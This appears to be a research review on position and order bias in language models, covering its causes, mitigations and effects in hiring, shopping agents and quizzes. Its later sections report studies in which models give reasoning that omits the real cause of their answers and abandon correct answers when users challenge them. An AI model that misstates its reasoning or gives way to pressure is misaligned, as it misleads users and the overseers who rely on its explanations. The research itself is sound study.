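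Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added the residual connections. In ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they measured how much each layer relies on attention and how much it carries forward. They used this to predict each position's influence, then compared the predictions with measured influence on 256-token inputs. The mismatch is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. Without residual connections, it was 0.62. It was still 0.60 when they assumed that every layer keeps half, as in the four-token example, because the start still dominates over 28 to 80 layers. With each layer's measured values, the mismatch fell to 0.09, and the predicted profiles were mostly U-shaped.

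They also strengthened or weakened attention in six of the models, and influence shifted towards the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that they correctly identified the main factors that determine influence. They leave the link to wrong answers for future work.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window matters to predicting the next word, at every layer of four models. The end mattered more with each layer, and the start less. Despite the apparent contradiction, these results and the theory of Wu and colleagues that depth favours the start may describe the same process at different stages. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so by the final layers that token must already contain all the information the prediction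 needs, including any from the start. Shuffling the words of a text hardly changed how much each position mattered, which suggests that these patterns don't depend on the text's meaning.

None of this makes a U shape inevitable, though Chowdhury's conclusion calls it that. Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither the mask nor the residual connections guarantee one by themselves, and that the outcome also depends on the model's weights and data.

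### What training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained models from scratch on memory tests that psychologists use with people. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns, and there were three tasks:

- In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally.
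- In running span, it had to reproduce only the last few words, with the number varying at random from one to seven. It therefore needed the last word every time, but the seventh from the end in only one trial out of seven.
- In the combined task, it had to do both for the same list.

The experiments used two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. After training on free recall, the models remembered nearly everything but tended to begin with the first words of the list. After training on running span, they recalled the end of the list better. On the combined task, both GPT-2 models were more accurate for words at the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. The Llama model still recalled almost every word, but now began from either end of the list.

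The combined task gave the start no extra weight, so the start's advantage must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues suspected the causal mask and tested two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, strongly favoured the start. T5, which reads the whole input in both directions, was about equally likely to begin recall at any position.

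Salvatore and colleagues also tested the role of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content. In many models, the first token is one. When the researchers disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, the advantage for the start of the list disappeared in free recall, but performance on the running span task barely fell. The intervention was crude because it affected everything else those layers do, and recall in the GPT-2 models got worse across the whole list.

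These tasks stand in for ordinary training text, but Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often such text requires recent or distant material. It is plausible that the next word usually depends most on the last few sentences. The researchers did get similar curves from a task closer to normal training, in which the model filled in the missing end of a sequence of symbols.

### Where the attention goes

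In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) measured attention in Vicuna-7B, using 20 passages and questions from the original lost-in-the-middle study. They averaged the attention each passage received just before the model began its answer. The passages at both ends received the most, even after a random shuffle.

They then examined questions that the model got wrong when the answer document was in tenth place. In 74% of these cases, the passage worded most like the reply was among the ten that received the most attention. The replies often resembled the first passage, whatever it contained.

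Hsieh and colleagues proposed that the attention to a document at position $k$ is the sum of its relevance and a term for the position:

$$\text{Attn}(\text{doc}, k) = \text{rel}(\text{doc}) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}.$$

If so, the difference in attention between two documents should be about the same at any position. The differences Hsieh and colleagues measured at different positions had a rank correlation of 0.76, so the formula is a fair approximation. It describes how position could affect an answer, but they leave open whether the positional term comes from the training text, the architecture or the training procedure.

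### Telling the accounts apart

The best way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to change one while holding the other fixed. If the architecture alone causes the weakness in the middle, a model trained on answers spread evenly over all positions should still do worst there.

Wu and colleagues tried this with small networks. The input consisted of eight items, each followed by a label, and a final item that matched one of the eight. The network had to give the matching item's label. With matches spread evenly in training, the networks favoured the start, more strongly with more layers, but showed no dip in the middle. When the match was always the first or the last item, networks with a positional encoding did best at both ends and worst in the middle. Together with the T5 result, this covers all four combinations:

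| How the model reads | Answers spread evenly in training | Answers only at the two ends in training |
|---|---|---|
| Each token draws only on earlier ones | Favours the start (Wu and colleagues) | Favours both ends, given a positional encoding (Wu and colleagues) |
| Each token draws on the whole input | Favours no position (Salvatore and colleagues) | Favours both ends, given a positional encoding (Wu and colleagues) |

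The causal mask alone seems to be enough to give documents at the start an advantage, but documents at the end seem to gain one only if training rewards it. The U shape that Chowdhury found before training describes how much each position influences the output. It doesn't show a dip in accuracy, because an untrained model can't answer questions.

The networks in the table were tiny or did very simple tasks. To settle the question, researchers could train two full-sized models on the same text and give one of them additional training on long-input questions, with the answers spread evenly across the input. If that model's accuracy still dipped in the middle, the architecture would be enough to cause the dip after all.

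Results from current models also suggest that training matters. In the document test by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy depended more on position in Arabic than in English. The architecture was the same for both languages, but the model was presumably trained on less Arabic text. This evidence is only suggestive, because Arabic text may take up more tokens and some of the difference could be chance.

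### Subtracting the positional term

If attention is the sum of relevance and a positional term, software can subtract the positional term. Hsieh and colleagues put a meaningless dummy document at each position and recorded how much attention it received. Suppose the dummy gets 5 units in first place, 1 in tenth and 4 in last, and the real passages in those positions get 6, 4 and 5. The first passage gets the most attention, but subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 1, 3 and 1, so the tenth passage ranks highest.

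Before the correction, an answer document in the middle of 20 was among the three documents with the most attention only 21% of the time, barely better than the 15% expected from guessing. After the correction, it was in the top three 68% of the time. So the model had largely picked out the right document, but the positional term hid this.

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the model's attention to follow the corrected values while it wrote its answer. They tested Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B on the real questions and on SynthWiki, a set of invented articles about fictional people. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent, for three positions among 20 documents:

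| Model and test | Answer 1st | Answer 10th | Answer 20th | Range over the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, real questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 24.6 → 14.7 |
| Tulu, real questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 21.6 → 18.4 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 16.6 → 17.6 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 35.5 → 21.0 |

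Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points. But the middle was still the worst position in three of the four rows, and Vicuna's range on SynthWiki grew slightly. The method also raised accuracy at the end, in one case by 15 points, so part of the gain probably comes from focusing attention on the most relevant document wherever it is, rather than from removing a bias toward certain positions.

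The method requires roughly one extra run of the model per document and access to the model's attention, so users of commercial assistants can't apply it. Hsieh and colleagues changed only the later half of the layers, because changing the earlier ones could make the output unstable. They also warn that some tasks may benefit from the model's greater attention to the beginning and end of the input.

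Both models date from 2023 and had large position effects to correct. Most recent models have much smaller effects when finding a single document in English, so evening out the positions could help them very little on that task.

### Sorting passages by attention

Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed in 2023, uses the positional preference instead of removing it. The software runs the model once, measures how much attention each document receives, and moves the documents that received the most to the end of the input. It then repeats this with the new order, typically five times.

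A single round might be enough if the software first corrected the attention for position. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested this on SynthWiki questions with about 28,000 tokens of documents. They didn't use dummy documents. Most documents in the prompt are irrelevant, so they estimated the positional term from the attention these received. The table gives accuracy in percent over 600 questions:

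| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the LLaMA model, one round already moved the answer document almost to the end, so there was nothing left to correct. For the YaRN model, which strongly favours the end of its input, the correction gained 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap to five rounds.

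An automated research system designed and ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper, with human review. It chose the settings using the same questions it used for the results, which would tend to make the correction look better than it is. That makes the correction's failure to match five rounds of sorting more convincing. It is less certain that repeated sorting does something beyond correcting for position, because the estimate of the positional term may have been poor. Position and relevance may also not simply add up. If a badly placed document produces only a weak signal of its relevance, subtracting the effect of position can't restore that signal, but moving the document closer to the end and measuring again can.

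Sorting doesn't always help, either. Hsieh and colleagues compared several methods on the same questions. These are accuracies in percent, averaged over three positions of the answer document:

| Model and test | 20 documents | 20, attention corrected | 20, sorted by attention | 20, sorted by relevance | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, real questions | 56.6 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
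| Tulu, real questions | 46.3 | 53.9 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 56.2 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 52.5 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 78.8 | 84.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 89.4 |

Sorting passages by attention raised Tulu's score by 15 points on SynthWiki but lowered it by almost two on the real questions. SynthWiki's distractors are random articles, while the real questions have distractors that look relevant, so sorting may have moved the wrong passages to the end. Five rounds of sorting also take about five times as long as an ordinary answer.

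### Training on answers at every depth

If training helps to cause the dip in the middle, developers might reduce it by spreading the answers in long training inputs evenly over all positions. Wu and colleagues' small networks showed no dip after such training, though they still favoured the start. In Salvatore and colleagues' symbol task, models trained with evenly spread gaps were almost equally accurate at every position, while the combined version of the training gave the same models a U-shaped accuracy curve.

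The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. Further training on long texts considerably reduced the middle dip in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, but the dip was measured by the probabilities the model gave to correct answers, and the training texts weren't designed to spread answers evenly. Chowdhury lists training aimed at the middle as an open question.

Such training adds no computation when the model answers, but it requires suitable data and access to the model. Hsieh and colleagues cite one such dataset, by He and colleagues (2023), and object that collecting the data and tuning the model takes a large investment. Developers who already train on long inputs should need much less additional investment to vary the answer's position.

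### Sending fewer passages

The last column of the table above shows the most practical result. Cutting the number of documents from 20 to 10 raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, a larger gain than correcting the attention gave in all four rows. Using fewer documents also makes each answer cheaper.

But this comparison favors the shorter input, because the answer document was always in it. A real search system that returns fewer passages will sometimes leave out the one with the answer. If the model always gets the question wrong without that passage, Tulu's accuracy on the real questions would still be higher with 10 passages as long as the cut removed the answer less than 18% of the time, since $46.3/56.2 = 0.82$. For Vicuna, the limit is only 6%. The limit is lower for a model that uses long inputs better, because it gains less from a shorter one.

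### Moving key material to an end

A developer can also rate each passage's relevance separately and put the most relevant ones at one end of the input. This takes an extra rating for every passage, but the original order doesn't affect the result. In the table, this method raised scores on SynthWiki by 10 and 17 points. On the real questions, it raised Vicuna's score by only 3 points and lowered Tulu's. Cuconasu and colleagues tested models from 2024 with real search results and found that rearranging the top passages barely improved average accuracy.

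The evidence from 2026 is stronger for moving the task than for moving the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues hid a maths problem in the middle of an 8,000-token input, adding a copy at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. To see whether the position or the repetition was responsible, they also put both copies in the middle:

| Model | Once in the middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
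|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 92% | 96% |

For Kimi K2.5, repetition alone explained almost all of the gain. MiMo-v2-Flash needed the copy at the end, and a Qwen model stayed at 4% with two copies in the middle. A copy at the end was less reliable in longer inputs. At 64,000 tokens, where the surrounding problems came with their solutions, it fully restored accuracy for two of the four models that had done worse in the middle, but the other two remained 10 and 12 points below their accuracy with the problem at the end.

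Anyone can repeat a few lines with almost no effort. The user with the lease could paste a second copy of the clause about leaving early directly before the question. But the user would have to know which clause matters, and someone who knows that may not need the assistant to find it. Users can repeat just the question after the document without knowing which clause matters. Switching on a model's thinking mode may also help.

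### Asking about the parts separately

Users who don't know where the answer is can split the document. If they split a sixty-page lease into six prompts of ten pages each, every clause is within about five pages of the start or end of its prompt. Shorter inputs also help with the errors that length causes regardless of the clause's position. The model reads the same number of pages in total, plus six copies of the question.

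Hsieh and colleagues mention two methods from 2023 that split long inputs, but didn't compare them with their own. The case for splitting therefore rests mostly on the evidence that shorter inputs are easier, and splitting has weaknesses. Chowdhury found smaller U shapes inside each section of a longer input, so the model probably uses the middle of even a short part less. A clause that depends on a definition thirty pages earlier loses that context. Five of the six parts don't contain the answer, but the model may give one anyway. If it did so for 10% of irrelevant parts, it would give at least one false answer 41% of the time.

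A safer version is to ask the model only to quote any clause about ending the lease from each part, and then to put the collected clauses in a new prompt with the question at the end. The user can check the quotations against the lease. The new prompt also brings together clauses that were far apart, such as a right to leave early and the notice period that applies to it.

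## In which everyday uses has position decided the outcome?

Position has decided some outcomes when models chose between job applicants, picked products in a shop, answered research questions and declined to answer. The clearest proof comes from rerunning the same case with only the order changed. Other studies randomize the order of the options across many cases. If one position wins more often than chance would explain, position must have decided some of those cases, but nobody can tell which. There is less evidence from everyday uses that models neglect the middle of a document. In one carefully measured case, the model had usually never received the page it seemed to have ignored.

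### Choosing between two job applicants

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models which of two applicants was better qualified for a job. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The study used ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. The models explained their choices at length, and GPT-4o mini extracted the chosen name from each response.

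Rozado posted the first version in May 2025, so the models are no longer current. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first applicant by a statistically significant margin. Reasoning before answering didn't remove the effect here, since the 21 included the thinking models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The remaining model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also reasons before answering, and it favoured the second applicant.

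The study was mainly about gender, so Rozado gave each pair of CVs to the models twice, swapping the names but keeping the CVs in the same order. No single decision therefore shows that order mattered. But the better CV was equally likely to be in either place, so over this many decisions the first CV's advantage must come from its position.

The 63.5% also implies a minimum for how often order decided the result. Suppose a model saw every pair in both orders. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which it chooses whoever comes first both times, and $c$ the share in which it chooses whoever comes second both times. In the remaining pairs, it chooses the same applicant both times, who is first in one order and second in the other. The share of choices that go to the first place is then

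$$b + \tfrac12(1-b-c) = 0.635, \quad\text{so}\quad b - c = 0.27.$$

In at least 27% of pairs, averaged over the models, the applicant listed second would have won if listed first. Random choices can't explain this figure, because they would raise $b$ and $c$ equally.

Position also mattered more than gender, since the models chose the applicant with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. The letter in an applicant's label seems to have mattered much less. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and put each label in both places equally often, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time.

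The 27% applies to close decisions. Language models had written all the CVs from similar instructions, so the two applicants were usually about equally qualified. Order should decide fewer cases among real applications, where some people clearly don't qualify. But Rozado points out that employers often end up with a few similar finalists, which is when they might most want help.

Other comparisons have the same form. Rozado cites a 2025 study by Puutio and Lin in which ChatGPT favoured the first résumé it processed. Developers also use models to judge which of two written answers is better, and there the first answer can benefit in the same way. GPT-4 already favoured answers in first position in 2023, according to research that Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) cite in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*

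### Shopping from a page of products

A shopping agent is a model that browses a shop's website and buys something for the user. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation shop to test these agents. Each page showed eight products copied from Amazon, such as fitness watches, staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person and told the agent to explain how each product performed before it bought one.

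Allouah and colleagues created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. In every version they shuffled the places and separately varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored". Because they did this at random, the better products had no tendency to stand in particular places. They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score $U$, and turned the scores into probabilities of being chosen:

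$$P(\text{product } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

If all eight products were identical, only the contributions of row and column would differ. An agent without an order effect would choose each place 12.5% of the time. Their estimates imply these percentages instead:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
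| | Bottom | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| | Bottom | 13.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| | Bottom | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product more than five times as often in the second or third place of the top row as in the bottom right corner. A user could reasonably tell GPT-4.1 "you picked it because it was first", but that would usually be wrong about Claude Sonnet 4, even though position strongly influenced its choices.

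These percentages apply to evenly matched products. Fairly small differences between real products can outweigh position. By the same estimates, moving from the bottom row to the top raises a product's chance of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 as much as an extra quarter of a star in its average rating, and by GPT-4.1 as much as an eighth of a star. The advantage looks larger when measured in price. A seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales to either model, but could add only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

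Position matters when sellers pay for placement. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were all less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag than the same product in the same position without one. But advertisers often get a place in the top row as well. With the two effects combined, a sponsored product that moved up a row would nearly triple its odds of being chosen with Claude Sonnet 4 and more than double them with GPT-4.1, but raise them by only 8% with Gemini.

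A simpler test comes closer to showing that position decided a particular purchase. Allouah and colleagues gave the agents pages of listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated listing in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%. Only position or chance could explain why the agents chose those listings over the others, but separating the two would require repeated runs of the same page.

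Shops usually list the best matches first, and the prompt didn't include any indication that this order was random. That could justify favouring the top row, but not GPT-4.1's preference for the left column or Gemini's for the right-hand columns. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the picture of the page with a plain list of product data, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini favoured the third, so the preference for certain positions isn't just caused by how the models read an image.

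An update can change the direction of the effect. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top. A seller or user who expected the official release to favour the same row as the preview would have been wrong.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Position affected shopping agents' choices mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort, which limits how much they think before acting. Some models were less likely to choose products in the middle of the list, and higher effort reduced this tendency in all of them. Wadi and Ma suggest that a product's displayed features may matter more than its position in the list when an agent does the searching. For the family with the health plans, the effort setting may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

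### A research assistant that kept answering D

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes an assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 5, that finds scientific papers, cites the relevant page and answers questions about them. On 50 multiple-choice test questions, it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its accuracy was 84%, which did not indicate a problem.

Chauhan suspected that the assistant favored the last option and had it answer each question with the options in three orders: the original, its reverse and a rotation. The letters stayed in their usual places while the option texts moved. The assistant took the majority answer, or kept the original one if all three differed. Four of the 50 answers changed, all from wrong to right, and accuracy rose to 92%. On a separate set of development questions, two answers changed from wrong to right, both away from the letter that the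 assistant had chosen too often.

This design varies only the order. For the four test questions whose answers changed, the answers from both new orders outvoted the original, so a user could reasonably blame the order. Some of the corrections may still be due to chance, because Chauhan could not control the temperature, and two more attempts in the *same* order would also often have outvoted an occasional error.

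The assistant's 22 D answers are weaker evidence of a preference for D than they seem. Chauhan compares them with the roughly 12 expected if the correct answers were evenly spread. But after the correction, the assistant still answered D 20 times and got only four of the 50 questions wrong, so at least 16 of those Ds were correct. D was therefore the right answer to at least 32% of the questions, which explains most of its apparent popularity.

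Four test answers changed but the number of Ds fell by only two, so at most three of the changes were moves away from D. Chauhan reports that all six corrections across both sets went in the predicted direction, which doesn't fit these counts if the prediction was a move away from D. The assistant's answers did depend on how the options were presented, but a preference for the last option can't explain every change.

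### Naming someone or saying "unknown"

A change of order can also affect whether a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B with extra training in Korean, including training to avoid stereotyped answers. The questions came from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The ambiguous ones don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Of the other two options, one fits a stereotype and one goes against it.

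Han gave the model 1,402 of these questions in all three rotations, keeping the settings and wording the same. On 7.8% of them, about 109 questions, the model switched between "unknown" and one of the other options. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, 95.4% when it came second and 95.2% when it came third. The model was slightly less likely to choose the first option, so some answers that unfairly named a person might have been "unknown" if that option had come later in the list.

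Of all the everyday cases here, this is the cleanest demonstration that order changed individual answers. Chance probably explains little of it. The model ran at temperature zero, and when Han evaluated one version of the model again in the same session, the share of stereotyped answers moved by only 0.013 percentage points. (That figure could hide a few changes that cancelled out.)

The order also decided whether the model passed its safety test. Han had required it to choose "unknown" on at least 93% of ambiguous questions. On a larger set of 8,139 questions, ten equally reasonable ways of assigning the rotations gave results between 92.60% and 93.16%, so the model passed with two and failed with eight. The half-point difference would hardly matter to a user, but a developer who ran only one arrangement could have released or rejected the model because of it.

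### Where models put the right answer in a quiz

Teachers and benchmark developers also use models to write multiple-choice questions. Tang and colleagues asked ten language models to write questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that accept images to write questions about pictures. They then counted how often the correct answer appeared in each position.

Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, except in questions about news articles. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to use B, and Gemini models tended to use B and C. Almost every model used D too rarely. If D were correct only 10% of the time, a pupil who noticed this could guess among the other three and be right 30% of the time instead of 25%.

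This isn't strictly an order effect, because the model receives no options that could be reordered. Tang and colleagues measured where models put answers, but didn't test whether moving those answers would change anyone's score. A teacher who complains that "the answer is never D" can check by counting, without the reordering needed to check the other complaints.

The letters seem to reduce the habit rather than cause it, since the correct answer came first more often when Tang and colleagues asked for four options without letters. In the school-subject questions, the model's internal numbers gave some indication of the answer's place while the model was still writing the question. Changing those numbers in Llama-3.2-3B moved the answer from A to B in up to about 22% of the cases the researchers tried. So the answer's place may be partly set before the model writes any options.

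Asking for a balanced set of answers reduced the imbalance, most of all in thinking models. DeepSeek-Reasoner had almost no imbalance on the news questions, and Gemini 3 Pro had almost none on the news or picture questions. Smaller models still had trouble balancing their answers. Using software to shuffle the options after the model has written them works for any model, as long as no option refers to the others.

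A quiz with unevenly placed answers can also distort tests of other models. If one model writes the questions and tends to put the correct answer at B, a second model that tends to choose B will score higher than its knowledge warrants.

### When the assistant seems to have ignored a page

In everyday use, it is harder to prove that a model overlooked part of a long input because of its position than to prove that it favoured an option because of its position. A tester can swap two CVs without changing what either says, but moving a section of a report or some clauses in a lease may change their meaning. A summary that draws mostly on the start and end of a report may also be fair, since authors often put their main points there. In a conversation, moving an instruction from the third message to the last changes what the model has already written before reading it.

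Chauhan's assistant shows another way to blame the wrong thing. In its original form, a keyword search chose four pages from each paper, and the model read only those. Chauhan checked 97 cases in which the assistant had found the right paper and annotators had marked the page with the answer:

| Did the search pass on a marked page? | Cases | Model cited something | Model cited the right page |
|---|---|---|---|
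| Yes | 52 | 48 | 45 |
| No | 45 | 31 | 7 |

The model failed to cite the right page in 45 of the 97 cases, and in 38 of those it had never received the page. A user who complained that the model "ignored page 14" would usually have been wrong about the cause. When the model did receive the page, it cited the right one in 45 of 52 cases, so position could explain at most seven of the failures.

The user would have had trouble noticing the difference. The prompt allowed the model to cite nothing, but in 24 of the 45 cases without the right page it cited a wrong one. (The seven correct citations all pointed to tables or figures, which the model could find in a list of captions.)

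Keyword search did badly because the pages of one paper share so much vocabulary. The lease has the same problem, since "tenant" and "landlord" may appear on every page. Chauhan's solution was to give the model each whole paper, typically about 19,000 tokens, or roughly half the length of the lease. The right page then always reached the model, as long as the software could read the paper. But with the whole paper as input, the model might again neglect the middle, which Chauhan names as the main threat to the solution but didn't measure.

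The search step that chooses what a model reads can have its own order effect. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested search systems on questions whose answers appeared at different points in a passage. Systems that compare texts by meaning, using lists of numbers called embeddings, did worse when the relevant information came late in the passage. Many assistants use this kind of search.

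If the product that processed the lease works this way, a clause at the bottom of page thirty-one might be harder to find than one at the top. The user would then be right that position caused the error, but the cause would be the clause's position within its own passage, and its distance from the start and end of the lease might not have mattered.

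## How can one find out whether a particular complaint is right?

"You picked the first option because it was first" can contain three separate claims:

- Models of this kind tend to favour the first option.
- This model would have recommended a different plan if the list had been in another order.
- The recommended plan is the wrong one for the family.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Studies of many answers can establish the general tendency. Someone has to rerun the question to find out whether order decided this answer, and compare the plan with the family's needs to find out whether it is a bad choice. The complaint about the lease also makes three claims: that models neglect the middle of long inputs, that this model missed the clause because of where it appeared, and that the model's answer was wrong.

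Knowing that an answer depends on order does make an error more likely, but many such answers are still right.

### From a general tendency to one answer

Even when a model has a strong order bias, the cause of a single answer remains uncertain. Rozado's models preferred the job applicant listed first in 63.5% of decisions, which implies that order decided at least 27% of the pairs. In 270 of every 1,000 decisions, whoever came first would have won. In the other 730, order made no difference, so the stronger applicant came first about half the time, which gives the first applicant another 365 wins. Of the first applicant's 635 wins, 270 were therefore due to order.

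So an applicant who lost to the person listed first and blamed the order would have been right in about 43% of cases. The figure would be higher if the models always chose the person listed second in some pairs, because order would then have to explain even more of the wins by people listed first. It would be lower if the CVs were less alike.

The probability that a complaint is right can vary widely with the circumstances of the question. Order matters most when the leading options are close, and longer lists increase the risk mainly by making the choice harder. In the single-pass tests by Huang and colleagues, the share of answers that one shuffle changed varied greatly between models and kinds of question, so the family can learn very little about their own case from knowing that models can be sensitive to order.

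Strong thinking models have been steadier on exam questions, but reasoning doesn't always help. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports how four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters made choices that reveal attitudes to risk. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the estimated position bias grew in all four, for instance from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen 3 it also reversed direction. Choosing health insurance is partly a decision about risk, so these results may be more relevant to the family's case than results from exams with one right answer.

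### What the model's explanation is worth

If asked why it chose the first plan, the model may give an explanation that leaves out the real cause. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then often chose A on a new question, and their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers when the prompt biased them toward those answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across the tasks.

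In later experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt, select the cases where it changed the model's answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the thinking model DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans found a higher rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, and 7% for the non-thinking model DeepSeek-V3.

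One of these hints resembles the pattern Turpin and colleagues used. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the prompt contains easy examples with a black square next to each correct answer, then a question with the square next to one option. Thinking models mentioned the square much more often than ordinary models. Gemini, for example, wrote that its own calculation pointed to A, but that it needed "to select the option marked with the black square".

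In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open thinking models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

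Suppose that order decides 20 out of 100 answers like the family's, and that the model's explanation mentions this in 40% of those cases and never in the others. Then 92 explanations don't mention order, and order decided the answer in 12 of those cases. If an explanation doesn't mention order, the probability that order decided the answer therefore falls from 20% to 12/92, or 13%. With a reporting rate of 90%, it would fall to about 2%, so for the models that report the effect of order most often, an explanation that doesn't mention it could be good evidence that order didn't decide the answer.

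But these rates probably overstate how often a model's explanation would reveal an order effect. A hint is text that the model can point to, whereas nothing in the family's prompt mentions a preference for whatever comes first. A user who reads only the final answer would also miss most of the acknowledgements that Young found in the thinking text.

A model's admission can also mislead. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested for false confessions by asking models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits on 17.5 to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

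Models can also give a convincing account of a bias after someone has shown them their mistake. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers, then gave them the correct answers and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. It had been the least accurate model, with 23% correct, and the most confident, at 88% on average. Its diagnosis may well have been right, but the model gave it after seeing both its mistakes and the correct answers. Lee used only three texts, so the percentages are weak evidence about other tasks.

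### Why a retraction proves little

An assistant that replies, "You're right, I apologise," and recommends another plan hasn't shown that the complaint is right, though users often treat this as proof. Models also abandon correct answers when a user merely questions them. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17% on average.

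Newer models differ enormously. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each answer they tried two challenges separately, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". The table counts the correct answers that each model dropped and the wrong ones that it corrected:

| Model | Correct at first | Dropped, "Are you sure?" | Corrected | Dropped, "You are wrong!" | Corrected |
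|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

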